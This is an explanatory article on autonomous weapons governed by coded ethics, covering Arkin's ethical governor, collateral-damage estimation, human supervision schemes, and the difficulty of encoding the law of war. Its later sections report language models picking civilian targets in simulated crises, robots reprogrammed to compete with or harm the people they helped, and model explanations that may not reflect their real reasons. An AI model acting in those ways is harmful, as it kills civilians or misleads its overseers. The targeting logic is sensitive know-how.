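# Robotic Armed Forces under a Coded Ethics and Human Supervision: How They Would Work and What Rules Govern Autonomous Weapons

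## The proposal and the law it must satisfy

A robotic armed force with a coded ethics is a proposed military force in which robots do most of the fighting, rules in their software limit when they may use force, and people supervise them and can stop them. The idea took shape in the 2000s, when the United States was sending thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly to deal with roadside bombs. A few engineers and philosophers began to ask what should happen once such machines could choose whom to shoot. The proposal is part of a wider debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once a person has activated them, identify, select and engage targets without anyone intervening. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Supporters of the proposal think it would save soldiers' lives and, more controversially, civilians' lives. Many opponents want a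 treaty banning the weapons outright.

No single official text sets the proposal out, but it has three parts.

The first is that robots replace soldiers in most combat. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, describes a future in which robots take over a growing range of dangerous missions, from searching caves and securing streets full of snipers to serving as front-line infantry.

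The second is an ethics code in each robot's software. The code would contain only the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when its troops may fire and can change from one mission to the next. Lin and colleagues thought these rules an acceptable substitute for morality, at least for a time, because lawyers have already written them down and a programmer who uses them need not choose between rival moral theories. They added that this was "much easier said than done".

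The third is human supervision. People watch a system that can act by itself, and they can stop it, but they do not approve each shot. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (2007), Arkin and Moshkina described a robot that carries out a mission people gave it and makes its own local decisions about lethal force, without needing human consent at that moment.

### Where the proposal comes from

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did the most to turn the ethics code into engineering. He took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that this was far less than any of his earlier Defense Department grants, and that Arkin suspected the small sum reflected the department's limited enthusiasm. The money paid for an opinion survey, a design and a working prototype.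 The design appeared in 2007 as a 117-page technical report. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reprinted the report's conclusion, in which Arkin described his first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

Two years later, Arkin (2009) told the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that the project had met all its goals, including embedding "an ethical code within a robotic controller". The prototype included an ethical governor, which checks each proposed use of force against the code, and Arkin's team tried it on a simulated drone. Nobody tested it on a battlefield, and Arkin never claimed it was ready for use there.

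The Navy-funded study by Lin and colleagues covered three issues that Arkin had mostly left out: legal responsibility, the risk of malfunction, and the effect on a country's willingness to go to war. Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group (2009), which Lin directed, published it in February 2009, also as a preliminary report. Lin and colleagues shared Arkin's standard of success, which was that robots would have to break the law less often than human soldiers do, even if they were not ethically perfect.

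A force made up mainly of robots goes further than Arkin was willing to go, and anyone who cites his work in favour of one is ignoring his conditions. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (about 2013), he wanted such machines used only "as adjuncts to human warfighters" and only in narrow, well-bounded situations. He also supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

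No government appears to have adopted the whole proposal. Arkin's final report carries a notice that its findings are not an official Army position, and when *Communications of the ACM* asked whether the Pentagon would use his design, he said he did not know. Interest did continue. McNally (2014), in *Seeking the ethical robot*, reported on a meeting where Arkin urged Army researchers to think about civilian casualties. Current US policy partly overlaps with the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, the policy permits autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By that account, people must determine that a use of the weapon will be lawful. The policy does not require the weapon to have its own ethics code.

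### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army sends 200 armed ground robots to hold a road beside a village. Each robot has cameras, microphones and a machine gun, and all of them run the same ethics code. Six human supervisors watch from a command post several kilometres away, so each oversees about 33 robots if all six are on duty. Enemy fighters want the road, which the villagers need to reach their fields.

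An attack by one of these robots has five steps:

1. **Find.** The sensors pick up something moving on the road.
2. **Identify.** The software works out what it is, say a pickup truck with four adults, one of them holding a long object.
3. **Select.** The software settles on the truck as a target.
4. **Engage.** The robot fires.
5. **Assess.** The robot checks the effect and either fires again or stops.

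The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, has performed the whole sequence for decades. The US Navy's description of it, which Arkin quotes, runs from search and detection through to "kill assessment". But the second step is easy for the Phalanx, because hardly anything except a missile comes at a ship so low and so fast, and a missile carries no people. Lin and colleagues noted that the gun runs fully automatically only as a last line of defence.

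On the road, most of the difficulty is in identification. Lin and colleagues sketched how a future ground robot might judge who is inside a building. It would combine sound, images, ground vibration and heat readings, rate each sensor's credibility, add reports from aircraft overhead, and estimate the probable number of fighters. The decision to fire would rest on that estimate, and they wrote that certainty "will not be possible".

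People can stand in three different relations to these steps. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons accordingly. With a person "in the loop", the robot delivers force only on a human command. With a person "on the loop", the robot selects and attacks under the eye of an operator who can override it. With people "out of the loop", it does so without any human input. Applied to the five steps, the scheme looks roughly like this:

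| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine or person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine suggests, person confirms | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Select | Person | Machine, unless a person objects | Machine |
| Engage | Machine, on a person's command | Machine, unless a person halts it | Machine |
| Assess | Person, with the machine's sensors | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |

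The road unit is an on-the-loop force, which means that its robots shoot unless a supervisor vetoes the shot. In an in-the-loop force, a robot holds its fire until a person commands it to shoot. If the road unit's supervisor is busy with another robot or the radio link has failed, an attack can therefore go ahead without a human decision. For this reason Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as out of the loop when it has a nominal overseer but the supervision is too limited to matter.

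### Which weapons count as autonomous

Even with six supervisors, the road unit is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, which other countries often borrow. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces the 2012 wording, which includes systems that an operator can override but that "can select and engage targets without further human input after activation". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon kept the core of this definition when it revised the policy in 2023. States have still not agreed on a common definition.

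A remotely controlled weapon differs in that a person decides to fire, even if the machine does other things by itself. Lin and colleagues described the SWORDS, a small tracked robot that could carry a machine gun and steer itself towards a location by satellite navigation, while a soldier at a safe distance did the shooting. Its ability to drive itself did not make it an autonomous weapon. The classification depends on whether a person or the machine identifies, selects and engages targets, and that can depend on software alone. Two robots of the same model could therefore fall into different classes, and an inspector could not tell which was which from the outside.

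Some semi-autonomous weapons are close to being autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its target without further help after launch, but the Congressional Research Service lists it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person decides on the attack. It need not be attached to a weapon. If a program at headquarters flags the pickup truck as a probable enemy vehicle and an officer then orders a strike, the officer has made the decision, at least formally. How much the officer really decided depends on how much the officer could check. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe battle management systems built on AI that sets goals and plans its own actions, and give a figure of 95 per cent automation for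 the tactical ones. They warn that unexpected behaviour in such a system could lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. A force could keep a person in the loop for every shot while software does nearly all the analysis behind it.

### The rules the code must express

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what a force may attack, and how. It binds both sides, whichever started the war, and makes no exception for machines. Both camps agree on this. Arkin accepts that nobody may lawfully use these robots until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality. Human Rights Watch holds that they never will, because applying the rules requires human judgment. Much of the law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its duties matter most for the road unit.

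**Distinction** is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. *If a farmer crosses the road at dusk with a hoe on his shoulder, the robots must not shoot him, even though the hoe looks much like a rifle from a distance.* In case of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian. This rule is hard to apply to a machine, because its identifications are always somewhat uncertain. Fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight on are also protected. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.

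**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. If a sniper is firing from the roof of a house where a family of nine is sheltering, destroying the house to kill him would very probably be unlawful, even though he is a legitimate target under the rule of distinction. The attacker must weigh civilian harm against military advantage before the attack, although the two have no common unit. Whether the attack is lawful depends on what the attacker expected, not on the harm that resulted.

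**Precautions in attack** are duties to verify targets, to choose the less harmful means, and to call off an attack that proves unlawful. *A robot is about to fire on a truck full of fighters when a crowded bus pulls up beside it. The robot must hold its fire if the likely harm to the passengers has become excessive.* These duties apply at all five steps of the attack, because a check when the target is selected is not enough if the scene can change before the bullets arrive.

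The **Martens clause** is a different kind of rule. It first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899 and takes its name from Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat. Where the treaties are silent, it keeps people under the protection of principles drawn from established custom, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". *A robot finds an enemy fighter asleep in a ditch: a soldier could lawfully shoot him, no treaty deals with a machine that makes the same choice by itself, and an objection would have to rest on the clause.*

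Human Rights Watch reads the clause as a prohibition on weapons that offend the public conscience, and thinks that fully autonomous weapons probably do. This is a strong reading, since the clause doesn't mention weapons. Arkin concedes that someone could argue this, but thinks it will be difficult until lawyers agree on what "public conscience" means.

Arkin's own survey gives his opponents some support. He reported that 56 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in either open warfare or covert operations, and that acceptance fell as control moved away from the human. The sample was unrepresentative: the typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, and only 11 per cent were women. But respondents from the general public were, in most cases, less accepting of robots in war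 than the soldiers, policymakers and roboticists were, so a more representative sample would quite possibly have objected more.

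## How an ethics code in software permits or blocks an attack

Before the robots on the road can follow these rules, someone has to turn them into checks that a computer can run before the robot fires. Arkin proposed leaving the robot's ordinary combat software mostly unchanged and adding a checkpoint after it. *Governing Lethal Behavior*, his 2007 technical report, describes four components. The ethical governor permits or blocks each shot the combat software proposes. Ethical behavioral control would limit the combat software itself so that it rarely proposed an unlawful shot. The ethical adaptor tightens the limits after a strike does more damage than the software predicted. The responsibility advisor shows the human operator what the robot will be free to do and prompts the operator to accept responsibility for it.

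Arkin's laboratory had prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor by 2009. The governor is the main component. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt added to steam engines to keep them within safe limits, and he intended it as an add-on. It sits between the software that chooses actions and the hardware that carries them out, so an army could in principle attach it to many kinds of robot, including simple ones that do no planning.

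### What goes into the governor

The governor needs four inputs: the action the combat software proposes, the robot's sensor data, the stored rules, and any intelligence that arrives over the military's network.

The sensor software has to assign each possible target a pair, (*p*, λ), where *p* is a class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each class. If τ for combatants is 0.95 and the software classifies the men in the pickup truck as combatants with a λ of 0.87, the robot may not attack them. It can try to raise λ, for example by moving to get a better view. Outside intelligence could also raise or lower λ, but Arkin's team had not settled on a method for combining it with the robot's sensor data.

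The governor runs after the sensor software has identified the target, which is the hardest step of the attack. The design therefore assumes that this software can tell fighters from civilians and accurately estimate how certain it is. Arkin's team called this a major assumption, but said they believed the problem was ultimately solvable.

Next, the software converts its data into statements that are either true or false: the target is inside the permitted zone, the target is near a hospital, the target is a convoy. It rebuilds this list every time the combat software proposes an action. If a bus pulls up beside the truck and the robot's sensors detect it, the list changes and the robot may have to hold its fire.

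### Prohibitions and obligations

The rules themselves are short database records. Each has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a switch that makes it active or inactive, descriptions in ordinary English for the human operator, a category, and a logical form that the computer evaluates. One of the prototype's records protects cultural property. Its logical form is

> TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

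and whenever both statements are true, the prohibition applies and the robot may not fire.

The prototype keeps the records in two places. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which seldom changes and can be altered only with special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Prohibitions can come from either source, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement. This is a sensible reading of the law, which forbids soldiers to attack certain people and leaves the decision to attack anyone to their commanders.

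In a slightly simplified version of Arkin's notation, let *P* be the set of all responses open to the robot and *L* the lethal ones among them, so that *L* ⊂ *P*. Let *F* be the set of active prohibitions and *O* the set of active obligations. A lethal response ρ in a situation *s* passes the rules only if

> (for every *f* in *F*, *f*(ρ, *s*) is false) and (for at least one *o* in *O*, *o*(ρ, *s*) is true).

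In words, no prohibition may apply, and at least one order must call for the shot. Call the set of lethal responses that pass, and that also survive the check on civilian harm, *E*. The governor then works like this:

> *G*(ρ) = ρ if ρ is nonlethal or belongs to *E*; otherwise *G*(ρ) = ∅.

The symbol ∅ stands for the null response, in which the robot doesn't fire. In the prototype, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports the rule that blocked the shot to the planning software so that the robot or a human commander can try something else.

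Under this logic, the robot holds its fire by default. It blocks a shot that no rule forbids and no order demands, whereas a human soldier would often be free to take it. However, the robot may kill someone if a programmer forgets a prohibition, while a forgotten obligation makes it too passive. A missing fact can have the same effect as a missing prohibition. If a cemetery is on nobody's map, the software treats "near a cultural landmark" as false, and the prohibition does not block the attack.

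### The estimate of civilian harm

A shot that satisfies the rules goes on to a collateral damage estimator, which stands in for the legal test of proportionality. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. For each one that breaks no prohibition, it combines expected damage to buildings and expected civilian, enemy and friendly casualties into one figure, which Arkin's team called carnage. It keeps the release point with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon gives an acceptable figure, the governor blocks the attack.

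People set the limits on collateral damage beforehand in a table. The prototype graded the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. At level 1 the robot could attack only if the expected collateral damage was zero. Level 2 allowed low damage, levels 3 and 4 allowed medium damage, and level 5 allowed high damage. Arkin's team stressed that these values were purely hypothetical. But any working version would need a table of this kind, and the people who filled it in would make most of the moral judgments, since the software only looks up the answer.

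An example with invented numbers shows what the estimator can and can't do. Suppose an armed drone supporting the road unit has found the pickup truck. The software has classed all four occupants as fighters, no prohibition applies, and the unit's orders call for an attack. The ceiling for this target is 1 expected civilian death, and the drone has three ways to strike.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of success | Result |
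|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0.2 | 60% | Permitted |
| Missile | 1.5 | 85% | Blocked |
| Bomb | 4 | 95% | Blocked |

The estimator checks the bomb first and rejects it because its 4 expected deaths exceed the ceiling of 1. It rejects the missile for the same reason and chooses the gun. The ceiling therefore lowers the chance of success from 95 to 60 per cent. If the truck stayed where it was, firing a second burst after a miss would raise the chance to 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), nearly as high as the missile's. Expected deaths would be 0.28 (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2), under a fifth of the missile's.

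If the ceiling is raised to 2, the estimator still rejects the bomb, but it accepts the missile and stops searching before it reaches the gun. A different search order would have reduced expected deaths by 1.3. The prototype picks the most effective weapon that stays under the ceiling, and minimises harm only among the ways of using that weapon.

The algorithm also does not add up expected deaths across strikes. Under a ceiling of 1, it would permit five strikes with 0.9 expected deaths each, although the total of 4.5 is more than was expected from the bomb that the governor blocked.

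The governor's decision depends on an estimate that may be wrong. An expected 0.2 deaths could mean a 5 per cent chance that a family of four is in a shed beside the road, where the burst would kill them all. If the family is there, the true figure is 4, the same as for the bomb, but the governor still permits the shot because its list of statements includes nothing about them. Overestimates block lawful attacks. If half the nearby houses are empty and the missile's true figure is 0.8, the drone passes up a strike that the ceiling would have allowed.

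Mistaken identity does more damage, because the estimator counts only bystanders. By the time it runs, the software has already classed the men in the truck as fighters, and their deaths do not count as civilian ones. If *q* is the probability that all four are in fact farmers, and a successful attack kills all of them, the honest figure for the gun is

> 0.2 + (*q* × 0.6 × 4) = 0.2 + 2.4*q*.

This exceeds the ceiling when *q* is above one third, and reaches 2.6 if the men are certainly farmers. A threshold of 0.95 should stop the attack long before that, but only if λ is accurate. If the classifier is overconfident, the same error lets the attack past both the threshold and the estimator, so the two checks are much less independent than they look.

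### After a bad outcome

The ethical adaptor is meant for cases where the estimate was wrong and people have died. It uses a mathematical model of guilt that Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, takes from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck. Guilt is a number in the software that rises when battle damage is unexpectedly high. As it rises, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons. Past a set maximum, the robot loses all of them. In the notation above, *E* = ∅, meaning that no lethal response is then permissible against any target.

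Arkin's team showed the adaptor working in simulation. It's a reasonable way to restrain a robot whose predictions have gone wrong, for example because a sensor is damaged. But it responds only to harm beyond what the software predicted, so a strike that was expected to kill one civilian and does kill one adds nothing to the guilt value. The robot also has to detect the harm, which is hard from the air when the dead are under a collapsed roof. And because the adaptor responds only after a strike has done harm, it can't protect the first victims.

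### The operator's part

The responsibility advisor works mostly before the mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that shows the operator the ethical aspects of a mission beforehand. The rule records include plain-English descriptions for this purpose. The governor's main loop checks that someone has assumed responsibility, and the robot has no authority to use lethal force until someone has.

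The advisor also deals with overrides during the mission. An operator can reverse the governor in both directions:

| Governor | Operator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the shot | Does nothing | Holds its fire |
| Blocks the shot | Overrides | Fires |
| Permits the shot | Does nothing | Fires |
| Permits the shot | Overrides | Holds its fire |

The proposal uses "human supervision" to mean that an operator can stop a shot the code allows. The design also lets operators order a shot the code forbids, which may surprise people who hear about an ethics code in a weapon. Communications of the ACM reported that the design had a stop button and that an override took two people. There is a case for allowing overrides, since the code will sometimes be wrong. For example, the map may show a hospital that closed years ago and is now an ammunition store. But because the code constrains only the robot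 and not the army, two people who agree to break the law can do so, although the robot will have notified them which rule they are breaking.

The code's owner can simply turn a rule off, because every rule record has a switch and the governor ignores inactive rules. An army that no longer wanted its robots to spare cultural property could do this without rewriting any software, but it would need two people with keys.

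### What Arkin's team tested

The governor ran in MissionLab, a simulator from Arkin's laboratory, on a simulated fixed-wing drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The team wrote a series of scenarios and described two of them in detail. In both, the drone was on a hunter-killer mission along a fixed route and could attack only inside two marked zones. The team deliberately set the combat software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an unlawful strike.

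In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones. The combat software proposed an attack, but the governor matched "near a cultural landmark" to the prohibition on attacking cultural property, blocked the strike and reported the reason.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The target had a military necessity of 2, so the table allowed only low collateral damage. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and an order to engage convoys required it. The estimator then searched for a bomb release point, rejecting those that would damage the hospital or the apartments, and found one that spared both buildings. The governor permitted the strike, although it might kill the people in the taxi.

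Arkin's team presented this as a success, and by the program's own rules it was one. It is also a real instance of the search order in the example above. In the team's made-up weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet, so it would probably have spared the taxi. The estimator did not consider the Hellfire because the bomb had already passed. The law leaves it to a human commander's judgment whether a 90 per cent chance of destroying a low-priority convoy justifies the harm to the taxi, but here the software settled the question with a value from a hypothetical table.

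The scenarios show that the logic runs and gives the answers its designers intended, but not how often a robot with a governor would kill the wrong people. The simulated drone identified its targets confidently and correctly, the map was complete, and no enemy tried to fool it. The team reported no error rate, and two demonstrations were too few to produce a meaningful one. The 2007 report's list of unsolved problems, which Schneier reprinted, includes putting the law into a form machines can use, which is a large part of the project.

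### Robots that predict consequences

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, tried a different method with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). Their robot carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings, whereas Arkin's governor checks a proposed action against written rules. Several times in each run, the robot simulates the outcome of each possible next move, scores the results for itself and any people nearby, and rules out moves that end badly. The experiments, which did not involve weapons, used small wheeled robots on a tabletop, with a marked area representing a hole in the ground and other robots representing people.

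When one "person" headed for the hole, the robot reliably left its own route and got in the way. When two did, it often failed. In 33 runs, it saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. This was partly because it would repeatedly set off towards one person, run the simulation again, calculate that the other was now slightly more urgent, and turn round.

In those 14 runs, the robot had the right ethical goal and could predict the danger, but it had no rule for sticking to a choice. Arkin's governor also evaluates each proposal afresh, but switching between permitting and blocking an attack would do less harm there, because the weapon would mostly not fire. The danger is greater when a system has a duty to act, such as steering a missile away from a crowd when there is another crowd on the other side.

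Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield then showed, in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), that small changes to the software can turn such a robot against the person it was helping. Their robot had information about which choice would win a guessing game, and it stepped in when a person was about to pick the wrong one. When Vanderelst and Winfield changed how the software scored outcomes, the robot began to compete with the person for the winnings. Another change made it aggressive, so that it worked to make the person lose. Both versions still used everything that had made the robot helpful, above all its ability to predict what the person would do and what the result would be.

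They concluded that engineering cannot prevent this kind of misuse and that preventing it takes law and governance. The same is true of weapons. A drone that can find the release point with the fewest civilian deaths can also find the one with the most if someone reverses a single comparison in the search. Arkin's two-key rule protects against one rogue technician or an intruder with one stolen password, but not against a government that holds both keys.

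### A weapon that can only refuse

Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and the ethicist Jai Galliott proposed a much smaller design in *AI in Weapons* (2018), which they called "minimally just" AI. People choose the target and order the attack as they do now. The weapon's software looks only for things it must not hit, such as a red cross or a person surrendering, and aborts or diverts if it finds one. They contrasted this with a "maximally just" machine, which also has to work out what it may attack and would need something like Arkin's full design.

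In the notation used above, minimally just AI keeps a few of the prohibitions in *F* and drops *O*, which a human order replaces. The technical task is far easier because software can learn to recognise a red cross on a white roof, whereas telling a farmer from a fighter depends on behaviour and context. Errors also have milder consequences. If the software fails to detect a red cross, the missile does what an ordinary missile would have done. If it detects one that isn't there, the attacker wastes a missile.

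An enemy who learns that a red cross turns missiles away has a strong incentive to paint one on a tank, which is illegal but easy. Commanders might also check their targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, so a missile that fails to detect a red cross could do harm that their own checks would have prevented. The article presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it gives no figures for how often such a weapon would refuse to attack when it should. Most civilians carry no emblem, so the system would not protect a family in an unmarked house.

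Minimally just AI is still the easiest version of an ethics code to defend, mostly because it does not need to replace anyone. For the same reason, it does little for a force made up of robots. The robots on the road have to find and select their own targets, and software that can only block attacks cannot do that.

### Measuring instead of building

Recent American government funding has gone into measurement. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called ASIMOV, named after the science fiction writer who devised the Three Laws of Robotics. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, to recipients including Lockheed Martin, the Swedish arms maker Saab and the University of New South Wales. The contractors are to develop benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does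 not build weapons or write software for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

One of these efforts comes from Arkin, who designed the governor. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and other colleagues, describes a DARPA-funded scoring system that they developed with engineers from Lockheed Martin. The system starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically, which nobody can test directly. It splits that claim into narrower ones under the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and keeps splitting them until a simulation can check each one.

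The weapon then gets a score for each principle. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal. A 1 means it just meets the law, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that baseline. Letters can be added for conduct beyond what the law requires, such as an A for actively trying to reduce civilian deaths instead of merely tolerating them within legal limits. The scheme does not yet define what it would mean to be 20 per cent better than legal.

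Testers rate the mission's difficulty and the weapon's capability beforehand, and the score combines these ratings with the weapon's behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission. Testing many variants is a clear advance on the 2009 work, because a governor that handles one arrangement of hospital, apartments and taxi may fail when the taxi moves. Hundreds of variants would reveal such a failure where a single demonstration could not. The score is meaningful only if the simulation resembles war closely enough, and the legal baseline still depends on a lawyer's judgment. Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2009 convoy, label their map of claims as under development, and report no scores for any weapon.

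Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the whole programme lasts 24 months, in two phases. Counting from the announcement of the contracts, it should end around December 2026, unless DARPA has extended it. DARPA's own description, *ASIMOV*, sets out aims and definitions but no results. A benchmark would be useful even to people who want these weapons banned, since it could show that a system fails, but neither they nor the weapons' supporters have one yet.

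### Language models as the judge

Language models could in principle replace the governor's rigid records. A model can read rules of engagement in ordinary English and apply them to a situation that no programmer foresaw, such as a farmer waving a white shirt from a tractor. But the army would lose the governor's best feature, which is that when it blocks a shot, an investigator can see which rule blocked it and which statements were true at the time. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the answer.

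Toby Drinkall tested how such models choose targets in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). He ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, and counted how often they picked civilian objects. All three did, with LLaMA averaging about 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini about 0.9, and the models accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. These models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Drinkall also tested general-purpose models as military planners, with no governor to check their choices, so his figures are a poor guide to a system built to apply a fixed set of rules. But the fourfold gap between LLaMA and Gemini would matter to any army that used a model this way, because changing the supplier could change how many civilians its robots would kill, even if nobody edited a rule.

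## Turning the law of war into rules a machine can apply

An ethics code can use only the facts that the rest of the software supplies. The governor's rule on cultural property begins with the statement TargetDiscriminated, which sounds like a legal finding but means only that a classifier's output passed a threshold. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the program does. He suggested substituting a name like G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed the program did it. Noel Sharkey used the phrase to criticize Arkin's talk of "ethical" and "humane" robots in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wanted a ban on robots that roam freely and choose whom to kill, partly because he thought nobody could program them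 to follow the law.

### Distinction and the missing definition

To apply the rule of distinction to the people on the road, a program would need to determine whether each of them belongs to the enemy's forces, whether any civilian among them is taking part in the fighting at that moment, and whether any fighter has surrendered or is too badly hurt to keep fighting. Sensors can detect some of the evidence, such as body heat, movement, the outline of a rifle or the colour of a uniform, but someone has to infer legal status from it.

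Sharkey thought that robots lacked most of what this inference requires. Their sensors could show that something was a human being but not much more, and the robots had no common sense with which to interpret what they detected. He also argued that there was no adequate definition of a civilian to translate into code. A computer can carry out any procedure that a programmer can write down, but the programmer has to specify every element of it. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the identification of civilians to common sense, and Additional Protocol I says only that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant.

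Sharkey was too pessimistic about sensors. He expected that even limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, might take as long as fifty years. Twelve years later, *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) lists several military systems that do something of the kind, including the American Project Maven, which detects, classifies and tracks objects in video, and TALIOS, a French system that recognises targets for the Rafale fighter. Software like this learns from examples, so nobody has to write a definition of a tank. General-purpose AI models can now describe a street scene in ordinary language and point out what is odd about it, which makes it seem unlikely that human-level common sense on the battlefield is "computationally intractable", as Sharkey suspected it might be.

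The objection about the definition also applies, in a different form, to systems that learn from examples. People have to label the examples, and whoever labels a photograph "civilian" must already have decided that the person is legally a civilian, often from facts that are not in the photograph. This is rarely a problem with tanks, because a tank's shape is nearly enough to identify it. But two men in identical clothes on identical motorbikes may be a fighter and a postman. Software can learn what fighters in a region usually look like, but a robot that acts on this will shoot some civilians because they look like fighters.

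### A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time

Vestner gives no accuracy figures for the systems he lists. Suppose the robots on the road have a very good system, which correctly identifies 99 per cent of fighters and 99 per cent of civilians. The village and its surroundings hold 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters.

The classifier flags 99 per cent of the 10 fighters, which is about 10 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 990 civilians, which is about 10 people too. Half of those it flags are civilians, although it made a mistake about only one person in a hundred. The result depends heavily on how many fighters there are to find:

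| Fighters per 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 900 | 891 | 1 | 99.9% |

For 95 per cent of its flags in the village to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,900, assuming it still caught 99 per cent of the fighters.

The certainty figure, λ, can hide the problem. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on pictures in which half the people were fighters, and checked that when it reported a λ of 0.99 it was right 99 times in 100. In the village, where only one person in 100 is a fighter, the same evidence gives only an even chance that the person is a fighter. The governor would still allow the shot, because 0.99 exceeds its threshold of 0.95. Engineers can correct for this if they know the share of fighters in the population, but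 an army seldom knows it, and it changes whenever a column of fighters passes through.

Looking twice would help a great deal if the two looks were independent. The robots would then flag about 9.8 fighters and 0.1 civilians twice. However, all 200 robots run the same software, so if one mistakes a hoe for a rifle, the next probably will too.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, compares national positions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Britain presumes that a person is a civilian only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends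 on how much the attack would achieve and how bad an error would be.

A programmer still has to enter a number. Vestner suggests that an army could require, for example, an 80 per cent probability that a target is a fighter, and should never go below 50. If the probabilities were accurate, a robot that fired at people who each scored exactly 80 per cent would kill, on average, one civilian for every four fighters. An army that sets such a threshold is deciding in advance how many such mistakes it will tolerate.

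### Surrender, wounds and part-time fighters

Even a robot that could always tell soldiers from civilians would sometimes shoot people it must not shoot, because protection also depends on what a person is doing and why. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines this as an individual's own involvement in acts of hostility, as distinct from the general conduct of the war. A villager loses protection while firing a mortar, but not for growing the food its crew eats.

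The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and monitors how armies observe it, gives a harder case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A civilian is stealing weapons from a military base, and a camera may not show why. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he is taking them to help the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as he is taking part in the hostilities.

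Vestner accepts that intent is the difficult part. Under the ICRC's controversial guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it does enough harm, causes that harm directly and is connected to the conflict. He thinks the amount of harm and the causal link can be observed objectively, but that the connection to the conflict depends on what the person intends. He expects armies to infer that intent from behaviour, much as they already do in "signature strikes", where they attack people whose activities fit a profile without knowing who they are. This would make the rule programmable, but only by replacing the treaty's test with an easier one based on behaviour.

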